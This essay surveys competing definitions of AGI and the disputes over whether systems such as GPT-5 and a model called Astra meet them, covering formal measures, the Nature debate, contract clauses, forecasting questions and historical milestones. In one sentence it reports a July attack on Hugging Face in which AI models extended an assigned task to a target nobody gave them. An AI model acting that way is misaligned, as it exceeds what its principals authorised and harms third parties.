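Here π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is its intelligence. An environment μ is any world or game that a computer program could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

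Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one whose shortest program is 5 bits long and a complex one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would score 0.9/32, or about 0.028. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one would score about 0.017. The first agent ranks higher because the simple environment has 32 times the weight of the complex one.

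Nobody can compute the sum exactly, mainly because nobody can compute K. Finding a program that simulates an environment shows that K is at most the length of that program. Establishing K exactly would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of these keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that tests agents on a random sample of short programs. The result depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

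The formula is more a standard for judging ideas about intelligence than a test of AGI. It makes breadth essential and doesn't depend on comparing the system with any particular group of people. But it sets no threshold, and it ignores how much computing power the agent uses, whereas Goertzel's description of general intelligence, which MIRI quotes, specifies "limited computational resources".

### Whether a single definition is possible

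Legg and Hutter had to choose how to weight the environments, and Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that every definition of AGI involves a choice of this kind. By a well-known result in learning theory, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the north". Completing it requires specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance, and how much computing power, time and outside help the system may use.

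Majumdar then lists nine requirements for AGI, including breadth, transfer, robustness and knowing when one is likely to be wrong. Breadth requires the system to succeed on a randomly drawn task with at least a certain probability, such as 95%. The first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof is that a system that is good at one task and bad at another will look general if the mix contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second.

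Majumdar also states a theorem on fragility, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. But the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows 5% failures and a system has none, tasks it can't do would have to make up more than 5% of the new mix. A tiny change would be enough only for a system already close to the limit.

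Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI, and so no AI could reliably certify itself by such a method. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding questions about what programs do. But evaluators don't need a general method. Programmers can prove that a particular program will stop even though no method works for all programs, and evaluators can likewise gather good evidence about a particular system. If the definition involves a finite list of tasks and a time limit, they can run the system on each task.

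Majumdar's paper therefore makes a strong case against claims that leave out the tasks and conditions, but a much weaker one against claims that include them. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, specify their domains and many of the tasks. Readers can dispute those choices, but the statement that GPT-5 falls short of their standard is still defined and meaningful.

Another argument against a single definition, discussed by Aguilera Briones, is that intelligence is partly a value judgment. On this view, people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities matter and what kind of future is worth building, and more test results won't change that. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts" in similar terms in the 1950s, with art and democracy among his examples. Fletcher and Khan also expect disagreement for a commercial reason, since many definitions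 come from the companies that build the models and tend to reflect what each company's own model does best.

This view explains why the argument has lasted so long, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer. A court interpreting a contract that mentions AGI has to decide what the term means there, even though the concept is contested. It can use a definition the parties chose for that contract without assuming that everyone else must accept it.

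### One claim under several definitions

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones tried to compare the definitions systematically by asking how well each would work as a public standard. Aguilera Briones rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people can turn it into a test and agree on the outcome, whether it requires breadth, whether it makes clear if the system must act autonomously, whether it specifies what or whom to compare the system with, and whether it will mean the same thing in a few years. The ratings are deliberately not added up.

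As an example, the paper then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable | The example claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad performance | partial | low | low | low | low | can pass |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | stays open |
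| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial | fails |
| Educated adult | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |
| Skill acquisition | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |

The claim holds only under the broad-performance definition, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the charter, it remains open for lack of evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim is persuasive partly because the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, although the claim requires only success on selected tasks. A supporter could reply that the stricter definitions set the threshold in the wrong place. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for choosing a different definition, but wants people to make it openly.

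Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, devised the criteria, did the scoring and wrote the example claim. He says that other people still need to repeat the exercise. The verdicts also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For example, the failure under the skill-acquisition definition is based on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, so it can't be applied to Astra. The verdict under the educated-adult definition is based on GPT-5's profile. The ratings of the definitions themselves don't depend on which model is newest, although another scorer might disagree with them.

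Alongside the scores, Aguilera Briones audits who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the definition. OpenAI wrote its charter, can revise it internally, and names nobody in it to certify that a system qualifies. The company could gain from declaring AGI when it raises money and from denying it when it faces regulation. Chollet's tests come from a non-profit foundation that publishes its revisions, but the same people design the tasks and decide when to change them. Hendrycks and colleagues graded the models themselves. None of this makes a definition wrong, but outside certification matters more when money depends on the verdict.

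Under the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in force from 2019, OpenAI made the initial decision on whether it had achieved AGI, according to public reports. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last until AGI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and made the remaining payments independent of any technological milestone.

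## How verdicts that AGI has arrived are reached and disputed

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI need a way to decide whether a system meets it. One way is to argue from the system's behaviour to the best explanation of it. Another is to check it against tests that researchers have proposed. Microsoft and OpenAI once tied the verdict to the terms of a contract, and forecasting sites publish rules in advance for what will count as AGI.

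### The case in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a short article by four academics at the University of California San Diego, among them a philosopher and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of the article. The argument goes roughly as follows:

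1. People have general intelligence, and we recognise it in one another from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as ordinary people show how much is enough.
3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mechanism or superhuman ability.
4. Current language models do well in many domains, at a level that we would accept as proof of general intelligence in a person.
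5. By the same standard, these models have general intelligence too.

Erika Johnson's summary for the university describes three tiers of evidence. At the Turing-test tier, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it performs at gold-medal level in academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third was not needed for AGI because few people reach it. They had good evidence for the Turing test itself, since another team at the university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human.

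Critics often object that language models make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them with confidence. This shows that error alone doesn't rule out general intelligence. But a commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they know less about, whereas a model's mistakes are hard to predict. Researchers can measure whether current models' mistakes are still hard to predict.

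A second objection is that models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a year. They are right about chess, but applying the point to intelligence assumes that learning speed is not part of intelligence, which is the question in dispute. Chollet's definition relies on almost the same comparison but counts the faster learner as more intelligent.

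Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't need a body. They cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and add that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it reached us only by radio. Daniel Story, commenting on their article, pointed out that it defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien could be brilliant without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, but that would be a choice of definition, and they would need a reason for it beyond calling the alternative an anthropocentric bias.

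They concede that models don't form goals of their own, and compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected that, on a plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, so an oracle would lack it however accurate its answers were. The comparison doesn't refute that view, because anyone who holds it will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent.

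### Whether the mechanism matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the step from behaviour to intelligence. He treats it as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for everything we know. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, contain a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. Such a table would pass the Turing test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

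The table proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues need only show that intelligence is the most likely explanation, and a table larger than the visible universe isn't a plausible alternative. Maudlin's other argument is a stronger objection. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so a good answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person.

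Weaker pieces of evidence can still make a stronger case together. Someone who suspects an apple is fake can cut it open, and evaluators can likewise test a model on problems that nobody has written about, such as the disputes under invented statutes. Maudlin's fruit example doesn't support his claim that no level of performance could be enough on its own.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls the *Nature* argument circular because engineers build the models to produce the signs of thought that the argument counts as evidence. This objection is strongest for conversation, where a model can succeed by sounding thoughtful, and much weaker when something other than a human reader checks the result. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof likewise either passes a computer check or fails it.

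Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that people and models aren't comparable because we already have a sufficient explanation of what models do, namely statistical prediction of tokens. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. But every machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no machine could meet this requirement, and neither could people if neuroscience were complete. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, doubts that token prediction explains much. He told Johnson that engineers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

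*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces part of this dispute to different levels of analysis, using a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A model could resemble people only in the problems it solves. Chen and colleagues think this resemblance is enough, while Maudlin also wants the steps to be similar.

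### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

The best-known reply also appeared in *Nature*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High benchmark scores can't establish such competence, since developers can train on the tests or on close imitations of them. The paper adds that current systems are brittle, struggle with long tasks, have no lasting goals, and rely on people to set up and correct their work. It concludes that these systems are not AGI, and that anyone who says otherwise has weakened the term's meaning.

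They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody infers that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input.

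This experiment is good evidence about those models because it identifies a difference with practical consequences. A person who uses such a model to vet sources will get too few warnings. The experiment doesn't show that every difference in process matters. The criticism wouldn't apply to a model that weighed evidence very differently from people but was unsure in the right cases.

They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper as a statement of the original standard. Its formula supports their demand for breadth, since it counts the rewards an agent earns across environments. But it counts only those rewards, regardless of how the agent earns them, which undermines their argument about process.

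The two sides disagree about several subjects, and most of these disagreements mix a factual question with a question of definition.

| Subject | Question of fact | Question of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | How often do models fail, and can they tell when they are likely to? | How many errors may an AGI make? |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Does success on tests carry over to them? | How far does it have to carry over? |
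| Process | Do models weigh evidence as people do? | Does an AGI have to? |
| Goals | Do models form lasting goals of their own? | Does an AGI have to? |
| Body | Not in dispute | Is controlling a body a cognitive task? |

More testing could answer the questions in the middle column without changing anyone's mind about those in the last column. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger's response to the *Nature* article, argues that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so whether AI has reached it may have no single answer. The post also notes that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction androids. A reader who accepts the argument about general intelligence may therefore come away believing something much stronger.

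### Which premises later results have overtaken

Some of the factual premises held for only months. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that AI's mathematical successes, which then included solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. OpenAI's proof in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known, removed that part of their case. The proof did less to weaken their claim that AI depends on people for direction, because OpenAI and Buckmaster still disagree about how much guidance the agents had.

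In March, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while members of the public finished about 42% of their attempts at the public games. These results made the claim that models can't cope with unfamiliar tasks look strong, a month after Chen and colleagues had credited such models with flexible, general competence. The harness accounted for some of the gap, but a person with general intelligence would have made more progress even with only brief notes to rely on. By September, Astra was scoring 62.7% with the Standard harness. That result supports a verdict that Astra is generally intelligent, but it can't show that Chen and colleagues were right about the models available in February.

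Complaints about reliability have held up better. In November the best models in Google's *Humanity's First Exam* still dropped from about 97% on single tries to 86% when they had to be right every time. This weakness is smaller than "brittle" suggests, but it would be noticeable to an employer in work such as bookkeeping.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that leading systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They cited two studies that first appeared in 2023. Both predate every model in the dispute, so this premise was out of date when they published it.

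Both sides accepted in February that models act only when someone gives them a task. The July attack on Hugging Face complicates this a little, because the models were carrying out an assigned task but extended it to a target that nobody had given them. An agent that chooses its own intermediate goals has more autonomy than an oracle, but less than a person who decides for themselves what to do.

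Marcus's own reaction to Astra weakens the reply's description of what language models do as "statistical approximation". The forum user gleem quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI* as writing that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because Astra explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. ARC Prize had seen the same thing in replays of Astra's games, where the model recorded objects and rules in a compact algebra of its own. If Marcus is right, he can still consistently deny that Astra is AGI, but he needs grounds other than "statistical approximation".

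### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society instead compared what Astra had demonstrated with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence, while stating that no such test is generally accepted. Its list goes well beyond the usual benchmarks to include the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test, Atari games, robot arms, automated laboratories and driverless cars.

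The published results leave much of that list uncovered. OpenAI had evaluated Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not on entering a stranger's kitchen or attending a university course. Even for the Turing test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, as it did for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must produce something that its designers can't account for from how they built it. That evidence makes it likely that Astra would pass too, but developers change how a model converses from one version to the next.

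The Lovelace Test also shows how much the result of a list of tests depends on which tests are included. Its designers wanted to detect originality. If Bergen is right that engineers can't explain how their models' abilities emerged, a great many outputs of large models might qualify, including dull ones. Vannacci, who thinks the mechanism is known, would presumably say none do.

Astra's scores varied widely on the tests that OpenAI did run. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Brockman had based his case for the AGI era on computer use, so Astra's failures on more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0 weaken that case more than the lack of a robot does.

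A list of tests is useful for finding gaps, but it can't be used to reach a verdict until someone decides how many tests a system must pass and which ones matter. The AGI Society's list mixes tests of one ability with tests of nearly every ability, so counting passes would give driving a car the same weight as holding a conversation.

ARC Prize avoided this problem by limiting what it claimed its test could prove. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that after Astra got one. Its reason is that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover few of those skills. Before the launch, it had also expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, and it admitted that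 this was a mistake, since Astra needed fewer actions than people did.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a simpler way to refute the claim, which is to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He told Information Age he was very confident that somebody would find some. A single example would disprove a claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not the claim in *Nature*, which allows for some gaps.

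### Ten tasks and a bet

When Marcus answered Huang in September, he pointed to criteria from a bet that he had made at the end of 2024. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Under the terms that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. The tasks are:

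1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
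8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Three of these tasks, the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, are beyond nearly everyone. Brundage would lose the bet if a system did only the other seven, even perfectly, so the system must also produce at least one prize-worthy achievement. That is far too strict for a test of whether AI matches an educated adult. It makes more sense as a test of whether AI matches humanity's best, and the bet drew partly on an essay about people at the top of their fields.

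The stakes show how confident Brundage was. He would pay $20,000 to a charity if he lost and Marcus only $2,000, so Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. Forecasters were more optimistic about AI doing single tasks, and gave a 99% chance that it would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030.

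According to gleem, Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. He may have been right on a strict reading of the bet's demanding terms. Astra had learned dozens of new games, but they were small grid puzzles, and the bet requires almost any video game. It had also put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, but the bet requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. Still, "none" suggests much less progress than there had been. A judge would give readers a better idea of where AI stood by reporting how close it was on each task than by counting only complete successes.

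### AGI as a clause in a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI. Microsoft was paying for access to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI had promised that its most powerful systems would serve its charitable mission. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, Microsoft's licence therefore excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models.

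In late 2024, *The Information* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. The companies' announcements don't contain this figure. Lawyers can apply a profit threshold more easily than the wording of OpenAI's charter, but it's a poor measure of intelligence, since a highly capable system that OpenAI gave away might never meet it.

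On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel did so or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. Requiring a panel improved the procedure for reaching a verdict, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members or the criteria they would use.

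The October contract also freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence independently, according to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). On April 27, 2026, the companies revised the terms again and separated the remaining payments from any technical milestone, and no panel ever ruled on an AGI claim under the contract.

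Four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and a large stream of revenue would have depended on its verdict. By September, OpenAI could say it had reached AGI without facing that review or risking that revenue. Brockman may still be right, but his claim is weaker evidence than one that would have gone to the panel. Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term by then, and holds OpenAI partly responsible because of the old clause.

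A contract can settle a dispute between its parties without showing whether the verdict is correct. If the panel had certified a system as AGI in 2026, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, but Chollet would have kept designing puzzles to test whether AI systems have general intelligence.

### AGI as a forecasting question

Forecasters need a rule that lets someone declare a question closed. Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities for future events, opened its main question about AGI in 2020. It asks when someone will first announce a single, unified system that can do all of the following:

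- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, using text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, the broad exam of academic knowledge, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS on the first attempt

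These criteria are much clearer than any definition of AGI, and together they cover conversation, manual work, knowledge and programming. They are still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

A system could meet these criteria without being general. The MMLU and APPS questions have been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of the answers. A robotics company could train a pair of robot arms on thousands of model kits, connect the arms to a language model and build the model Ferrari, but the same arms might be unable to change a nappy. The rule that the system must be unified makes this harder, but judges would have to decide how closely the parts need to be connected.

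The question's criteria can also exclude a very capable system. A system that ran a company and made scientific discoveries would not count if it had never controlled a robot. One that gave good answers to everything might fail the Turing test because its developer had trained it never to pose as a human. GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't settle the Turing test requirement, since its conversations lasted five minutes and the question requires two hours.

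An easier question on the same site, about "weakly general" AI, requires the system to do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training. The limit was sensible when it was written, because it guarded against heavy practice on the test. But today's models train on so much of the internet that they have probably seen hundreds of such exams, so a model could solve research problems and still break the rule.

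Because all four conditions must hold, the AGI date is the date the last one is met. If the other three are nearly certain to be met earlier, a forecast of AGI is in effect a forecast of when a robot will build a model car. A headline that experts now expect AGI two years sooner might then reflect only progress in robot hands.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a test that would be harder to prepare for. A judge designs the tasks and reveals them to the AI and a human subject only when the test begins. Developers could not train on the specific tasks beforehand, but the outcome would depend on which tasks the judge thought of. Forecasters would then have to predict the judge's choices as well as the system's abilities.

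### When it is fair to move the goalposts

When sceptics raise a standard that a system has just met, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. The complaint is often justified. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a habit of responding to progress in AI by redefining real intelligence as whatever only humans can still do. No machine could ever qualify under that definition, because any task a machine learned to do would stop counting.

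But some revisions correct a mistake about the test. Researchers learned from chess computers, for example, that chess doesn't require general intelligence, a possibility Newell had allowed for. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that as we make progress toward machine intelligence, we learn as much about the question as about the answer. People are poor judges of which tasks are hard, partly because evolution made some very difficult ones, such as walking and seeing, feel easy.

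Some demands that sound new are decades old. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. So a critic who asks for physical and social skills in 2026 isn't necessarily inventing new requirements for Astra.

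A sceptic who raises the bar should be able to explain how the system passed the old test without the ability that test was meant to detect. "It had seen the questions" is an explanation others can check, while "that isn't real intelligence" doesn't explain how the system passed. If the claim is about matching people, the new standard should also be one that people could meet. The sceptic should also give the system credit for what it did. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would never solve a famous open problem, and now says that mathematics was never important, is evading the evidence.

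Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped write the educated-adult definition but answered Huang in September with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge is partly wrong, since Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks before that definition existed and almost two years before Astra. But the two standards are inconsistent. A system could score 100 on the definition Marcus co-wrote and still fail the ten-task bet because it had not written a prize-winning book, so he should say which standard he means when he denies that a system is AGI.

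ARC Prize has a better defence, since it said in advance what a perfect score wouldn't prove. It is now working on tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Few ordinary people could pass either kind of test, so a system could fail one and still match an ordinary person.

Companies can also loosen or tighten their criteria for AGI to suit themselves. Huang's test in March was a billion-dollar company, and in September he offered no test. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would need continuous learning. *35 Thoughts* describes this as a gap its author had never heard him mention before. Altman may have had good reason to add the requirement, but anyone at OpenAI who calls Astra AGI should then show that it learns continuously or explain why that no longer matters.

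## Showing that a milestone is a step toward AGI

People who won't call Astra AGI often call it a step toward AGI. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

"A step toward AGI" can mean that less remains to be done, or that the method behind the milestone can do the rest. Chen's 80% is a claim about how much remains. Brockman's argument from computer use is closer to a claim about method, since he expects one general interface to give AI access to every kind of computer work. A milestone alone can't establish either claim, because it shows only what a system has done, and both claims are about what no system has done yet.

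### What remains, and what could cover it

Showing that a milestone has brought AGI closer requires a list of what is still missing and some idea of how hard each item is. The educated-adult definition provides a list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so there is no trend to extend for that item. This is not visible in the total scores, where a straight line through the two models' results reaches 100 in early 2029.

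Even when benchmark scores rise, nobody knows how much progress a point represents. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares benchmark scores with temperature: one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a huge gain in ability or almost none. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from 0% to 1% matters far more than going from 50% to 60%, because it shows that the system can make them at all. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but a claim like Chen's depends on how much better, and according to Lewis no existing measure shows that.

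The claim about method needs evidence that the same method has already overcome several kinds of obstacle, and a reason to think the remaining obstacles are similar. Fletcher and Khan argue that matching people in one domain, such as coding or translation, is evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. Machines have had such competence for decades. They think the recent change is that a single system performs plausibly in a wide range of contexts, and this range supports a claim about method better than a record in any one domain does.

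### The first-step fallacy

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its makers expected to solve machine translation within three to five years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, came to think this kind of optimism involved a "first step fallacy", in which people took for granted that because the first step had succeeded, the last step would too.

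Bar-Hillel's best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a child looking for a toy box. To realise that "pen" means playpen here, a translator has to know how big toy boxes and fountain pens are. A larger dictionary and more grammar rules wouldn't supply that knowledge, so progress on simpler sentences was no evidence that a method based on them could handle this one.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the objection to AI as a whole. He wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart compared early claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The monkey is a few metres closer, but climbing trees can't take it the rest of the way.

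One reply from defenders of AI, in The New York Review of Books, was that the field's old boasts mattered less and less for judging its prospects, since researchers had moved on to more cautious strategies. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, accepted much of the history in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), but wrote that he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. Because he had never offered an optimistic timetable, the failure of other people's timetables doesn't refute him.

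The most convincing reply is that some first steps do lead to further progress. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and models of the brain. In 1958 the second school produced the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that learned to sort patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer couldn't compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and interest collapsed. Networks with more layers can compute these functions, and by the late 1980s researchers had a practical way to train them. Today's language models descend from those networks and can handle the example of the box and the pen.

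Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the method he examined, but he went too far when he claimed that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen". His argument shows that early success isn't enough to establish that a method will reach its goal, but it can't show that the method will fail. To show that, critics need to identify a specific obstacle and explain why the method can't overcome it. Minsky and Papert did both for networks with a single layer, but not for networks with several.

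### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the "AI-complete" tasks

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems people apply their minds to. Beating the world chess champion took forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on chips made for chess, and scoring them with a formula its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Almost none of this was useful for problems without exact rules and a known way to score a position, so although Deep Blue completed one line of work very well, it was a poor first step toward anything more general.

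AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a better claim than Deep Blue to being a step toward AGI. Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and from playing against itself. Evidence that its method was more general came later. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and in 2019 MuZero mastered all three and dozens of Atari games without being given the rules.

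Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train AlphaGo, to teach language models to reason. But those models got most of their breadth from training on enormous amounts of text, which AlphaGo never had. Someone who called AlphaGo a step toward AGI in 2016 was right about one ingredient, but would have been wrong to expect reinforcement learning alone to be enough.

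Researchers also called tasks that seemed to require general intelligence "AI-complete", by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. It is a theorem that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. If there were a similar theorem for computer vision, translation or driving, solving one of these would prove progress toward AGI. Nobody has proved one, so calling a task "AI-complete" was only ever a guess that it is hard for narrow systems.

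The guess was wrong about driving, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities but can't do anything else. It was closer to the truth about translation. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks, and tested it mainly on translation. It beat the previous best English-to-German result by about two points on a hundred-point scale. That modest gain gave little hint that nearly all of today's leading language models would use the design or a close variant. Deep Blue's victory was front-page news, but it led to almost no further progress.

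### How far a milestone should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem shows how much a milestone should change someone's opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain route, such as training language models with more reinforcement learning, leads to AGI. If it does, the forecaster expects a particular milestone by next year with 90% probability. Let *q* be the chance of reaching the same milestone even if the route is a dead end. Once the milestone arrives, the probability that the route leads to AGI is:

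(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

| Chance of the milestone on a dead-end route (*q*) | Probability that the route leads to AGI, after the milestone |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 10% | 79% |

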